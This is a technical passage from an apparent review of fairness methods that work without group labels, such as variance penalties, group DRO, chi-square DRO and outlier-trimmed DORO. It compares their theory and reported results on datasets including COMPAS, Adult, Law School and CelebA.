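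With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy in per cent. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. The MultiNLI task was to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training settings | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
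|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Group DRO's success depended on regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty on large parameters that was 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than the default, or stopped training early. Some training losses then stayed well above zero, and group DRO could influence which ones. When used with ERM instead, regularisation reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% with the stronger penalty and 6.7% with early stopping, because the model stopped fitting the rare examples first.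 The type of regularisation also mattered, since a stronger penalty on large parameters didn't improve worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI.

VFair's weights can remain unequal even when all the losses are tiny, because it divides each loss's distance from the average by the standard deviation. But unequal weights may not change the final model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for a broad class of methods that weight the training examples, including methods that change the weights at every step.

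Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds some combination of the examples' input vectors to the parameters. So whatever weights the method gives the examples, the parameters always equal their starting values plus a combination of those vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent, only one set of parameters of this form fits all the examples. The weights affect how training gets there, but any method that brings the training loss to zero ends with those parameters. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits and a model with 784 parameters. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

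The result also holds for very wide neural networks, even with weak regularisation. For squared error, if the average training loss stays below $\epsilon$, predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount that shrinks like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The example weights can therefore matter only if regularisation makes the model fit its training data noticeably worse. The proofs assume very wide networks and unlimited training time, and real networks meet neither condition exactly.

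*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) attributes the limited success of giving rare classes more weight to gradient descent on log loss, which tends towards the same solution regardless of the weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that the weights do matter early in training. They trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. With ERM, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights based on class frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

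In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simplified mathematical model, both methods end with the same predictions, but ERM learns the rare classes later as the imbalance grows. If the common classes are 100 times as large, ERM takes ten times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. With weights based on the square root of class frequency, the last distinction never takes more than about 1.4 times as long as the first. A variance penalty does not use class or group frequencies. It could have a similar effect early in training, when the rare digits had higher losses, but they did not test this.

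Regularisation also mattered in an experiment with a language model. *STaR-DRO* (2026) trains Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters, with a method that gives more weight to recorded groups whose losses stay high. In one comparison on this model, when weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, was made ten times stronger, the highest group loss on held-out data fell from 0.34 to 0.29 and the lowest fell from 0.22 to 0.21.

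A developer who uses a variance penalty on a large network should therefore combine it with early stopping or strong regularisation, and compare the result with ERM under the same settings. The training examples and the starting point do affect the final model, so Zhai and colleagues also suggest more varied training data and pretraining on large datasets, neither of which requires group records.

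### Settings and warning signs

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the loss. If a developer measures house-price errors in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, squared errors become a million times larger and their variance a trillion times larger. $\lambda$ then has to be a million times smaller to keep the same balance between the mean loss and the variance. The strength of a standard-deviation penalty doesn't depend on the units.

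Batch size also matters, particularly with label conditioning. Suppose 5% of applicants default and each batch contains 32 people. About 52% of batches will then have at most one defaulter, which makes the variance among defaulters zero or undefined. The penalty will mostly act on people who repay. Larger batches help, as does keeping a separate moving average of the loss for each label.

During training, the developer should record the average loss, the loss variance, the lowest example weight and the spread of the predictions, on both training and held-out data. If any example weight is negative, the developer should reduce $\lambda$. In a task with two outcomes, the network may be collapsing to a prediction of 0.5 for every example if its predictions bunch together while the average log loss approaches 0.693 or the average squared error approaches 0.25. If the variance is near zero on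 the training data but much higher on held-out data, the network has probably memorised its training examples, and a larger $\lambda$ is unlikely to help.

Lower variance on held-out data is a better sign, but the model may have achieved it just by becoming less confident. In the example with a true probability of 0.9, the average loss of the worst tenth falls from 2.30 to 1.29 at $\lambda = 1$, although no group is better off. A comparison that takes little compute can detect this. The developer moves all the ERM model's predictions towards 0.5, by multiplying $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ by the same factor for everyone, until its held-out loss variance matches that of the penalised model. In the example, a factor of 0.44 turns 0.90 into 0.725 and reproduces the penalised model exactly. If the penalised model has neither a lower average loss nor a lower loss for the worst tenth than this adjusted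 ERM model, there is no evidence that the penalty did more than lower the model's confidence.

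## Penalising only high losses with distributionally robust optimisation

A strong variance penalty can give low-loss examples negative weights. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) avoids this by training a model against the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit, using only non-negative weights.

### The chi-square ball

Give each example $i$ a weight $w_i$, where the weights are non-negative and average 1. A common way to limit them is

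$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-1)^2 \le r .$$

The left-hand side is called the chi-square divergence, and the weightings that satisfy the inequality form a chi-square ball of radius $r$. A radius of zero allows only equal weights, which gives ERM.

Papers scale the radius differently. Duchi and Namkoong (2019), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, put a factor of ½ in front of the sum and divide the radius by the number of examples $n$, so their $\rho$ corresponds to $r = 2\rho/n$. All chi-square radii below are values of $r$ in the formula above.

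Because the differences $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, the reweighted average loss equals

$$\bar{\ell} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar{\ell}) .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most $\sqrt{r}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. It reaches that value when $w_i = 1+\sqrt{r}\,(\ell_i-\bar{\ell})/\sigma$, which are the weights that a standard-deviation penalty of strength $\sqrt{r}$ gives the examples. If none of these weights is negative, the worst reweighted loss is $\bar{\ell}+\sqrt{r}\,\sigma$, and DRO is the same as penalising the standard deviation. If any is negative, these weights lie outside the ball and the worst reweighted loss is lower.

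In the running example, where 80% of losses are 0.1, 15% are 0.4 and 5% are 0.9, the two methods agree up to a radius of 5.3. Above that, the standard-deviation penalty gives negative weights to the examples with a loss of 0.1, while DRO gives them a weight of zero.

### Which radius covers which group

To put all the weight on a group of size $p$, each member needs a weight of $1/p$ and everyone else a weight of zero. The average squared distance from 1 is then

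$$p\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^2 + (1-p) = \frac{1}{p}-1 .$$

A ball of this radius therefore contains every group of size $p$ or larger, so the worst reweighted loss is at least as high as the average loss of any of these groups. For a 10% group, the radius is 9 and its square root is 3, which is also the multiplier in the ceiling from the mean and standard deviation.

With that radius, the worst reweighting in the running example gives a weight of 2.1 to the losses of 0.4 and 13.7 to the losses of 0.9. The weighted average loss is then 0.742, compared with 0.772 from the variance ceiling and 0.650 for the average of the worst-served 10%. It is above 0.650 because the ball allows weights above 10, whereas a 10% group gives each of its members a weight of 10. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the worst-fraction average never exceeds the chi-square value.

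Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger radius, $(1/p-1)^2$. In their proof, a group member's weight differs from 1 by at most $1/p-1$, and they apply that bound to everyone. For a 10% group, the radius is then 81 instead of 9.

| Smallest group | Worst-fraction average | Worst loss at radius $1/p-1$ | Worst loss at radius $(1/p-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.270 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 20% | 0.525 | 0.576 | 0.860 |
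| 10% | 0.650 | 0.742 | 0.900 |

A radius of 81 covers groups as small as 1.2%. The guarantee still holds for the 10% group, but training concentrates on a much smaller set of people than the developer intended. In the example, that set is everyone with the highest loss.

### A convex substitute for the variance penalty

Duchi and Namkoong wanted to solve a practical problem with Maurer and Pontil's variance penalty. The standard deviation of the losses usually isn't convex, even when the loss itself is, so gradient descent can get stuck before it finds the lowest point. They illustrate this with a model that predicts one number $\theta$ for data spread evenly over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with the absolute error as its loss. The standard deviation is 0.75 at $\theta = 0$ and dips to 0.71 on either side, so there are two separate low points. It stays at 1.41 for any $\theta$ above 2, so it penalises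 a prediction of 1,000 no more than a prediction of 2.

The worst reweighted loss doesn't have this problem, because a weighted average of convex losses is convex if no weight is negative, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. So if the original loss is convex in the model's parameters, as in logistic regression, the robust objective is too. For neural networks, neither objective is convex, so this advantage disappears.

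Duchi and Namkoong aimed to improve generalisation, and their radius shrinks as data accumulate. With $\rho = 3$ and 10,000 examples, $r$ is 0.0006. A ball that small protects only groups that make up at least 99.94% of the population. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the worst reweighted loss falls short of $\bar{\ell}+\sqrt{r}\,\sigma$ by at most $r$, which is negligible here. At a radius of 9 this bound is uninformative, so the shortfall has to be calculated directly. It is 0.03 in the running example. DRO therefore closely matches the variance penalty when the radius is tiny, but can behave quite differently when the radius is large enough to protect a minority.

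Their classification experiments are relevant to groups because robust training improved performance on rare classes while only slightly reducing it on common ones.

The link with variance also holds for other kinds of ball. In *DuetMoE*, Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from equal weights. For a small KL radius $\rho$, they show that the robust loss is approximately the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. They apply this robust loss within recorded groups of patients, to protect patients whose high losses would be hidden by their group's average. On retinal images grouped by race, they measured how well the model's outline of the optic cup overlapped with the reference outline. For the worst-served 10% within a group, the average overlap was up to 8.4 percentage points higher than with a model that adapts to each group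 but lacks the robust loss.

### Ignoring losses below a threshold

Searching over all possible weightings would be slow, but the same worst-case loss has a simpler form, known as the dual:

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)^2}\right\} .$$

(Hashimoto and colleagues print a constant with an extra factor of 2, which belongs to the definition of the divergence with a ½ in front.)

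Examples with a loss below the best threshold $\eta$ have no effect on training, and the others get weights proportional to how far their loss exceeds $\eta$. In the running example with a radius of 9, the threshold is 0.31, so the well-served 80% get zero weight.

DRO ignores people with low losses, which is better than giving them negative weights, as the variance ceiling can. Suppose a change to the model raises the loss of the 80% from 0.1 to 0.3 and helps nobody. The variance ceiling for a 10% group falls from 0.772 to 0.742, so a developer minimising it would count the change as an improvement. The robust objective stays at 0.742. Raising someone's loss never lowers this objective, but it doesn't always increase it either, so a developer who uses DRO still needs to monitor the average loss, which almost doubles here from 0.185 to 0.345.

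To train a model, Hashimoto and colleagues fix a threshold and minimise the average squared amount by which losses exceed it. They repeat this with other thresholds. If the loss is convex, a binary search finds the best threshold.

Discarding most of the data makes training less stable. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train on only the examples with the highest losses in each batch, and always keep at least half of the batch. They explain that keeping 30% of a batch of 128 would leave 38 examples, which can cause large, erratic updates early in training. Keeping 10% would leave 12 examples.

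### Keeping minority users

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on the simulation in which ERM gradually drives one group of users away. Accuracy on the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs with ERM, but stayed at about 80% with DRO. They had set the threshold for a minority of 20%, but even when the minority made up only 1% of users, accuracy on it was 75%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, a group can't shrink below a chosen share of users. Suppose users leave in proportion to the errors they encounter, no group keeps more than 90% of its users from one round to the next, and a group supplies 20% of new users. If that group starts above 10% of all users, it will stay above 10% as long as its error rate is no higher than 20%. A developer could in principle use DRO to keep the error rate within that limit. But the condition depends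 on how users react to errors, and Hashimoto and colleagues say it is hard to verify in practice.

Their second test involved real people. They trained simple autocomplete models on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographics into African-American English and Standard American English. They varied the share of African-American English in the training data from 10% to 90% in five steps and used two training methods, which produced ten systems. Each of 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used one system to retype ten tweets written in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing.

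From these answers they simulated how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for Standard American English. The comments suggested that people cared more about the system completing slang than completing common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what people valued.

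The test measured less than these figures suggest. The workers were retyping other people's tweets, so the researchers assigned their "group" to them. The researchers measured retention with a survey question and didn't observe whether users came back.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) studies a related setting, where a model's predictions change the data it later receives. In a simulated population with an unlabelled 20% minority, stronger robust training narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups but lowered overall accuracy.

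Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. DRO prioritises the examples with the highest losses, which may not come from the groups that have suffered discrimination. If a well-served group contains a few people with very high losses, DRO may focus on them and do little for a group whose members all have moderately high losses. This is a serious limitation for a lender with legal duties towards particular groups.

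### Why robust training can return the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They prove three theorems about DRO over balls defined by chi-square, KL and similar divergences, and all three suggest that this kind of DRO does little for classification.

Theorem 1 concerns zero-one loss and requires no assumptions about the model. If a classifier has an error rate of $e$, its worst reweighted error rate at a radius of 9 is $e + 3\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ when $e$ is at most 10%, and 1 when $e$ is higher. An ordinary error rate of 2% becomes 44%, and 5% becomes 70%, but the order of the classifiers never changes. Picking the classifier with the lowest robust error rate therefore also picks one with the lowest ordinary error rate, unless all the candidates tie at 1. This is again because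 the average of zero-one losses determines their whole distribution.

Developers usually train on log loss, though, and Theorem 2 covers that case. If the model can represent any function and the developer knows the true distribution of the data, the robust classifier makes the same decisions as the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate, at least wherever the worst reweighting puts any weight.

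For the lender whose applicants all have a 0.9 chance of repaying, the worst reweighting at a radius of 1 gives defaults four times their original weight. This lowers the repayment rate to 0.6, so the robustly trained model predicts 0.6. A larger radius moves the prediction towards 0.5 but never below it. Below 0.5, repayments would have the higher loss, so the worst reweighting would put more weight on them and raise the prediction again. The model becomes less confident without changing its decision, much as it does with a variance penalty.

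A model that can represent any function can treat each type of applicant separately, so it never has to do worse on one group to do better on another. Real models often face that trade-off. DRO helped in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, where the best straight-line classifier for one group gets only half of the other group right.

Theorem 3 also applies to models with limited capacity, and to any finite dataset, as long as the model outputs a single number. Under these conditions, ERM with some steeper loss could converge to any solution that robust training converges to. A steeper loss is more sensitive to examples that already have a high loss. In the dual form for the chi-square ball, robust training with the threshold $\eta$ fixed is ERM on the steeper loss $\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2$.

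Under a further condition, the steeper loss is also a legitimate loss for ordinary classification, so Hu and colleagues conclude that training still aims for the classifier that is best for the original data. However, two legitimate losses can lead a limited model to different classifiers, and one may serve a minority better. The condition also requires that an example the model is completely undecided about still has some weight. Such an example has a log loss of 0.693 in natural logarithms, and the threshold in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation was 0.95. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the example would get no weight and the argument would not apply to their simulation.

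Regression is different because developers often train and evaluate with the same loss. If they care about squared error, training on a steeper version of it can lower the squared error of the worst-served people, and there is no decision threshold to hide the change. However, the steeper loss is sensitive to outliers. If an error is ten times as large, its square is 100 times as large, and squaring the excess over a low loss threshold makes it count roughly 10,000 times as much.

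Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, using linear classifiers. In one set of tests, they merged classes into broader ones and treated the original classes as hidden groups. The table gives the error rate in per cent under the worst shift in the mix of those groups.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO without groups | DRO with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
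| Satellite images | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letters | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

DRO without groups did worse than ERM on all four. When the groups were the classes themselves, it beat ERM on two of eight datasets. The version with known groups gives every example in a group the same weight, so it can't give extra weight to individual mistakes. For a small chi-square radius $r$, its objective is the average loss plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the coarse standard deviation, which is the spread of the average losses across recorded groups. However, its ordinary error rate on the letters was 34.2%, against 17.5% for ERM.

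The experiments used a KL radius of 0.5, which covers only groups that make up at least 61% of the population. They therefore provide little evidence about DRO with a radius chosen to protect a 10% minority, although the theorems hold for any radius.

### A mislabelled example looks like a badly served person

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for the majority group (90% of the population) and 0.5 for the minority group (10%). Suppose also that 2% of the population, all in the majority, have the wrong label. The losses are 0.05 for correctly labelled people in the majority, 0.69 for the minority and 3.0 for the mislabelled people.

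With a radius of 9, the mislabelled 2% of examples get 40% of the total weight, compared with 2% under ERM. That is almost as much as the whole minority, which gets 45%, so much of the robust method's training goes towards fitting wrong labels. Hashimoto and colleagues foresaw this problem and left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a method for mislabelled data that uses almost the same mathematics as distributionally robust optimisation, but looks for the reweighting that makes the loss lowest instead of highest. It assumes that examples with high losses are probably mislabelled, whereas distributionally robust optimisation treats them as neglected by the model. A developer who has only the losses cannot tell which assumption is right.

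Zhai and colleagues found that DRO performed relatively poorly on large real-world tasks where some groups were under-represented, and that its results were very unstable from one stage of training to the next. They traced part of the problem to outliers. On the COMPAS reoffending data, DRO became more stable when they removed examples with persistently high losses, and unstable again when they flipped some of the remaining labels.

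Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), sets aside the share $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses at each update and applies DRO to the rest. In the example above, trimming 2% removes exactly the mislabelled examples, so all the weight goes to the minority. Trimming only 1% would leave the mislabelled examples with 26% of the weight.

The guarantee for DORO assumes that the trimmed share is at least as large as the true share of outliers, and that extreme losses are not too common. The developer therefore has to know roughly how many labels are wrong. But guessing too high discards correctly labelled examples. If every label were correct, trimming 2% would remove a fifth of the minority's examples at each step, and a badly served group that made up only 2% of the population could disappear from training altogether. Zhai and colleagues also used group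 labels to choose their models' settings, which a developer without such records couldn't do.

### Later attempts to handle outliers

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out that DORO's guarantee applies to the model that minimises its objective, and that nobody has shown that the training algorithm finds that model or comes close. They also criticise the method in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, because its error bound grows with the number of features. When the allowed shift between training and test data shrinks to zero, that method becomes a version of the worst-fraction average, which is sensitive to outliers.

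Li and colleagues give an algorithm and prove that its error in the robust objective is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, even if someone inspects the training data and replaces a share $\epsilon$ of it with arbitrary examples. The proof covers linear models with losses that grow at most linearly with the prediction error, which excludes squared error.

This result is less useful for hidden groups than it seems. The method uses a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far the data points may move rather than how much their weights may change. For these models, that amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. This protects against small shifts in people's features, but it doesn't single out a tenth of the population that the model serves badly.

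The method in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) is closer to DORO. It also trims first and then concentrates on the worst-served share of what remains. For ordinary losses, it includes the worst-fraction version of DORO as a special case. Kim, Jo and Chae extend this approach to models of how long patients survive, where one patient's loss depends on the other patients in the data. They choose their settings by the highest losses on validation data, so they need no group labels in training or validation.

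In a simulation, 90% of the training data came from one group, 8% from another, and 2% were outliers. The score was how often the model correctly ranked two patients by survival, where guessing would score 0.5. A standard model scored about 0.55 in the worst group. With robust training, the score fluctuated widely without trimming but was stable at about 0.70 with 5% trimming, even though only 2% of the data were outliers.

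They then added artificial outliers to two medical datasets. For linear models on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, DRO with trimming gave the worst group an average score of 0.613, compared with 0.574 for DRO without trimming and 0.501 for a standard model. But the trimmed method's predicted survival probabilities were slightly less accurate than the standard model's. On FLC, which contains blood tests and survival times from the general population, the scores were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, in the same order. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues therefore have good evidence that trimming helps with outliers of the kind they created, but weaker evidence that it helps on every dataset.

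*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) uses a smoother criterion that does not optimise for the worst case directly, and finds that it still tends to give outliers too much influence. The paper therefore adds the same kind of trimming and proves a convergence result for the combined method.

All of these trimming methods require the developer to choose how much to trim. To inform that choice, the developer can check a random sample of the highest-loss examples by hand and estimate how many are wrong.

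## What experiments with variance penalties found

Two teams have tested penalties on the variance of individual losses without giving the training algorithm group labels. Khani and colleagues used logistic regression in 2019, and Wang and colleagues tested VFair in 2024, mostly on small neural networks. Both teams reduced the loss variance sharply with little increase in average loss. Only the VFair tests directly measured performance on the worst-served recorded group, and the improvement there was much smaller. That group's error fell by 1% to 3% in four of the five tests where the model predicted a number. In tests where it predicted a category, the gain was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

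### Logistic regression on four datasets

Khani and colleagues chose four datasets that fairness researchers often use.

| Dataset | Examples | Attributes | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 99 | Whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 14 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
| German credit | 1,000 | 22 | Whether a person is a good credit risk |
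| COMPAS | 7,214 | 5 | Whether a defendant reoffends |

Without a variance penalty, the loss variance and the coarse loss variance, which measures the spread across recorded groups, were both high on all four datasets. But a dataset with a lower loss variance than another could have a higher coarse loss variance, so using loss variance to guess which dataset had the largest gaps between recorded groups could have given the wrong answer.

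Adding the label-conditioned variance of the log loss to the objective halved that variance and raised the average loss by only 2–3%. The guarantee for unknown groups improves by less than this suggests, because the bound on a group's loss depends on the standard deviation, which falls by only 29% when the variance is halved. That standard deviation also comes from the ordinary variance, which includes the difference in average loss between labels. For example, if the ordinary variance is 0.040, of which 0.010 lies between labels, halving the other 0.030 leaves a total of 0.025, and the standard deviation falls by 21%.

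On German credit and Communities and Crime, the average loss on test data fell along with the variance, provided the separate penalty on large parameters was weak. These two datasets have about 45 and 20 examples per attribute, so a logistic regression can easily overfit them. The other two datasets have more than 1,400 examples per attribute, and the variance penalty did not reduce the average loss on them. This pattern fits Maurer and Pontil's reason for proposing the penalty, which was to do better on new data. The results are a good reason to try the penalty on a small dataset, but they don't show that any group caught up with the others.

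The best evidence on groups comes from Khani and colleagues, who compared two penalties. One used the ordinary loss variance, which ignores the recorded attributes, and the other used the coarse loss variance, which requires them. They measured the coarse loss variance of both models on test data. On German credit, the ordinary penalty reduced it substantially and the coarse penalty did not. On Communities and Crime, the ordinary penalty also offered the better trade-off, as long as it was weak. They suggest that the ordinary penalty sometimes generalises better because coarse loss variance is harder to estimate.

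Part of this improvement may be a measurement effect. Khani and colleagues split the German test set of about 300 people by six combinations of age and sex and two credit labels, which gives 12 cells of around 25 people. With cells this small, chance differences between cell averages add roughly 3% of the loss variance to the coarse loss variance. A penalty that halves the loss variance also halves this noise, so the measured spread across groups falls even if the true gaps stay the same. The correction that Lum and colleagues proposed after the 2019 study would separate the drop in noise from any drop in the true gaps.

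They also reported a large reduction in racial gaps on COMPAS. Without a fairness penalty, the model had 66.8% accuracy, and its false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by 18 percentage points and its false negative rates by 30. With a penalty on coarse loss variance, accuracy was 66.1% and the gaps were 2 and 10 points. A stronger penalty gave 65.6% accuracy and gaps of 4 points each. But this penalty needs the recorded attributes, including race, for everyone in the training data. The result is therefore evidence for penalising differences between known groups, but it doesn't show that reducing ordinary loss variance closes racial gaps.

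### VFair when the model predicts a number

Wang and colleagues hid group membership during training and used it only for testing, as the unknown-group case requires. They compared VFair with ERM on five regression tasks and averaged ten runs of each. On Adult, Law School and COMPAS, the model predicted a binary label as if it were a continuous value. On Communities and Crime it predicted the crime rate, and on AgeDB, a collection of face photographs, the person's age. For most tasks the groups were combinations of sex and race. For Communities and Crime, whose examples are places rather than people, they were 16 combinations of four attributes.

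The table gives squared errors, with ERM's figure first and VFair's second. The best group's error is the worst group's error minus the reported gap.

| Dataset | Loss variance | Average error | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0494 → 0.0252 | 0.1137 → 0.1149 | 0.1434 → 0.1424 | 0.0351 → 0.0432 |
| Law School | 0.0489 → 0.0366 | 0.1288 → 0.1295 | 0.1975 → 0.1908 | 0.1242 → 0.1245 |
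| COMPAS | 0.0323 → 0.0047 | 0.2308 → 0.2315 | 0.2449 → 0.2383 | 0.2199 → 0.2290 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.8752 → 0.6744 | 0.4115 → 0.4117 | 1.0972 → 1.0640 | 0.0316 → 0.0186 |
| AgeDB | 0.0057 → 0.0023 | 0.0425 → 0.0357 | 0.0432 → 0.0363 | 0.0417 → 0.0351 |

VFair's clearest success was on Law School. The worst group's error fell by 3.4%, far more than variation between runs would explain, and the best group's error barely rose. On Communities and Crime the worst group's error fell by 3.0%, but that error varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. On AgeDB it fell by 16%, but so did the average error. Men and women had almost the same error to begin with, so VFair improved the model overall but had little gap to narrow.

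The effect of reducing variance on the worst group's error differed widely across datasets. For each 10% cut in variance, the worst group's error fell by about 1.3% on Law School and on Communities and Crime, 0.3% on COMPAS and 0.1% on Adult. A developer therefore can't use the size of a variance reduction to predict how much the worst group will benefit.

The gains were small because nearly all of the variance that VFair could remove was within the recorded groups rather than between them. If all group averages lie within a range $R$, the between-group variance is at most $R^2/4$. With ERM, the group averages on COMPAS differed by at most 0.025, so differences between groups accounted for less than 1% of the loss variance. The same bound gives at most about 3% on Law School and 6% on Adult.

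On COMPAS, the guaranteed ceiling on the average loss of any half of the population fell from 0.41 to 0.30, but the error of the worst recorded group fell by only 0.0066. The recorded groups were already well below the old ceiling, so lowering it did not require much change in their errors. The lower ceiling still has some value because it also covers unrecorded groups.

### Who paid for the smaller gaps

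The gap between the best and worst groups narrowed on all five tasks, but for different reasons. On Adult it shrank by 0.0091. The worst group's error fell by only 0.0010, well within the variation between runs, while the best group's rose by 0.0081, or 23%. Most of the reported gain in fairness therefore came from higher error in the best group, which is close to the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe.

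On COMPAS, about 42% of the narrowing in the gap between the best and worst groups came from the worst group improving, and the rest came from the best group getting worse. The losses are close to 0.25, the loss from always predicting 0.5. ERM's average loss was 0.019 below that baseline and VFair's was 0.0185 below. VFair did not collapse to a constant predictor, but neither model had much predictive power to distribute among the groups.

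Less confident predictions may explain some of the 85% cut in variance on COMPAS. Wang and colleagues did not compare VFair with an ERM model adjusted to the same variance, so it is hard to tell how much VFair learned about the people whom ERM served badly.

VFair made the worst group's error more consistent across runs on COMPAS and Adult, a benefit that the averages don't show. The standard deviation of that error fell from 0.0076 to 0.0021 on COMPAS and from 0.0113 to 0.0034 on Adult, so a developer who trains only one model is less likely to get one that is unusually bad for that group. The standard deviation stayed about the same on Law School and grew on AgeDB.

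### VFair when the model makes a decision

For classification, Wang and colleagues trained the models with log loss and compared groups by accuracy. The next table again lists ERM first and VFair second, with accuracy in per cent. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The 95% intervals are calculated from the variation over ten runs.

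| Dataset | Loss variance | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Change in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.339 → 0.082 | 84.7 → 84.7 | 80.2 → 80.4 | +0.2 (−0.5 to 0.8) | 0.54 |
| Law School | 0.370 → 0.063 | 85.6 → 85.4 | 74.5 → 75.3 | +0.8 (−0.8 to 2.3) | 0.33 |
| COMPAS | 0.156 → 0.019 | 66.7 → 66.8 | 63.2 → 63.9 | +0.7 (−0.5 to 1.8) | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.401 → 0.117 | 92.8 → 93.4 | 89.8 → 91.1 | +1.3 | – |

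On the first three datasets, VFair removed 76% to 88% of the loss variance. Worst-group accuracy rose on all three, but not significantly. The intervals allow for a gain of up to two points on Law School, but they all rule out an improvement close to what the fall in variance might suggest. Wang and colleagues conclude that, without prior information about the groups, harmless improvements in fairness are possible in regression but not in classification.

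VFair made the same prediction as ERM for 96.6% of people on Adult and 95.9% on Law School. Overall accuracy on Adult stayed the same, so among the 3.4% of predictions that changed, about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. One would expect so few changes if the penalty mainly affected the model's confidence, and the result agrees with Hu and colleagues' theorems, in which robust training can leave a classifier's predictions unchanged. Two ERM runs would also disagree about some people, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many.

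CelebA was the exception, with worst-group accuracy rising by 1.3 points, about twice the rise in overall accuracy. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The worst group's F1 score improved more than its accuracy, from 70.2 to 75.7, while the overall F1 score rose from 91.4 to 91.9. On Adult, the worst group's F1 score rose from 72.2 to 72.7.

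Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger network used for images gives VFair more possible solutions, including some that are fairer at the same average loss. Their table supports this only weakly, since it includes just one image classification task and doesn't report how much those results vary between runs. If the explanation is right, the penalty should help more on larger models, provided they don't fit their training data so closely that the penalty stops working.

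### How much the VFair tests can show

VFair trains the model to have low loss variance, and Wang and colleagues also report loss variance as one of their measures of fairness. They measure it on test data, so it shows that the reduction carried over to new examples. But it is not independent evidence that any group is better off, and it should count for less than the results for the recorded groups.

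They also split the test sets of Adult, Law School and COMPAS at random into 4, 10 or 20 groups, repeated this 100 times, and ranked three models each time. With 10 or 20 groups, VFair had the smallest gap in every split. But random groups are the easiest case for a variance penalty. The average loss of $m$ randomly chosen people typically differs from the population average by about $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses, so a model with a lower $\sigma$ will almost always have smaller gaps between such groups. With 200 people in each group, the typical difference on COMPAS would be 0.013 for ERM and 0.005 for VFair. These gaps are sampling noise, unlike a lasting gap between speakers with different accents or between ethnic groups.

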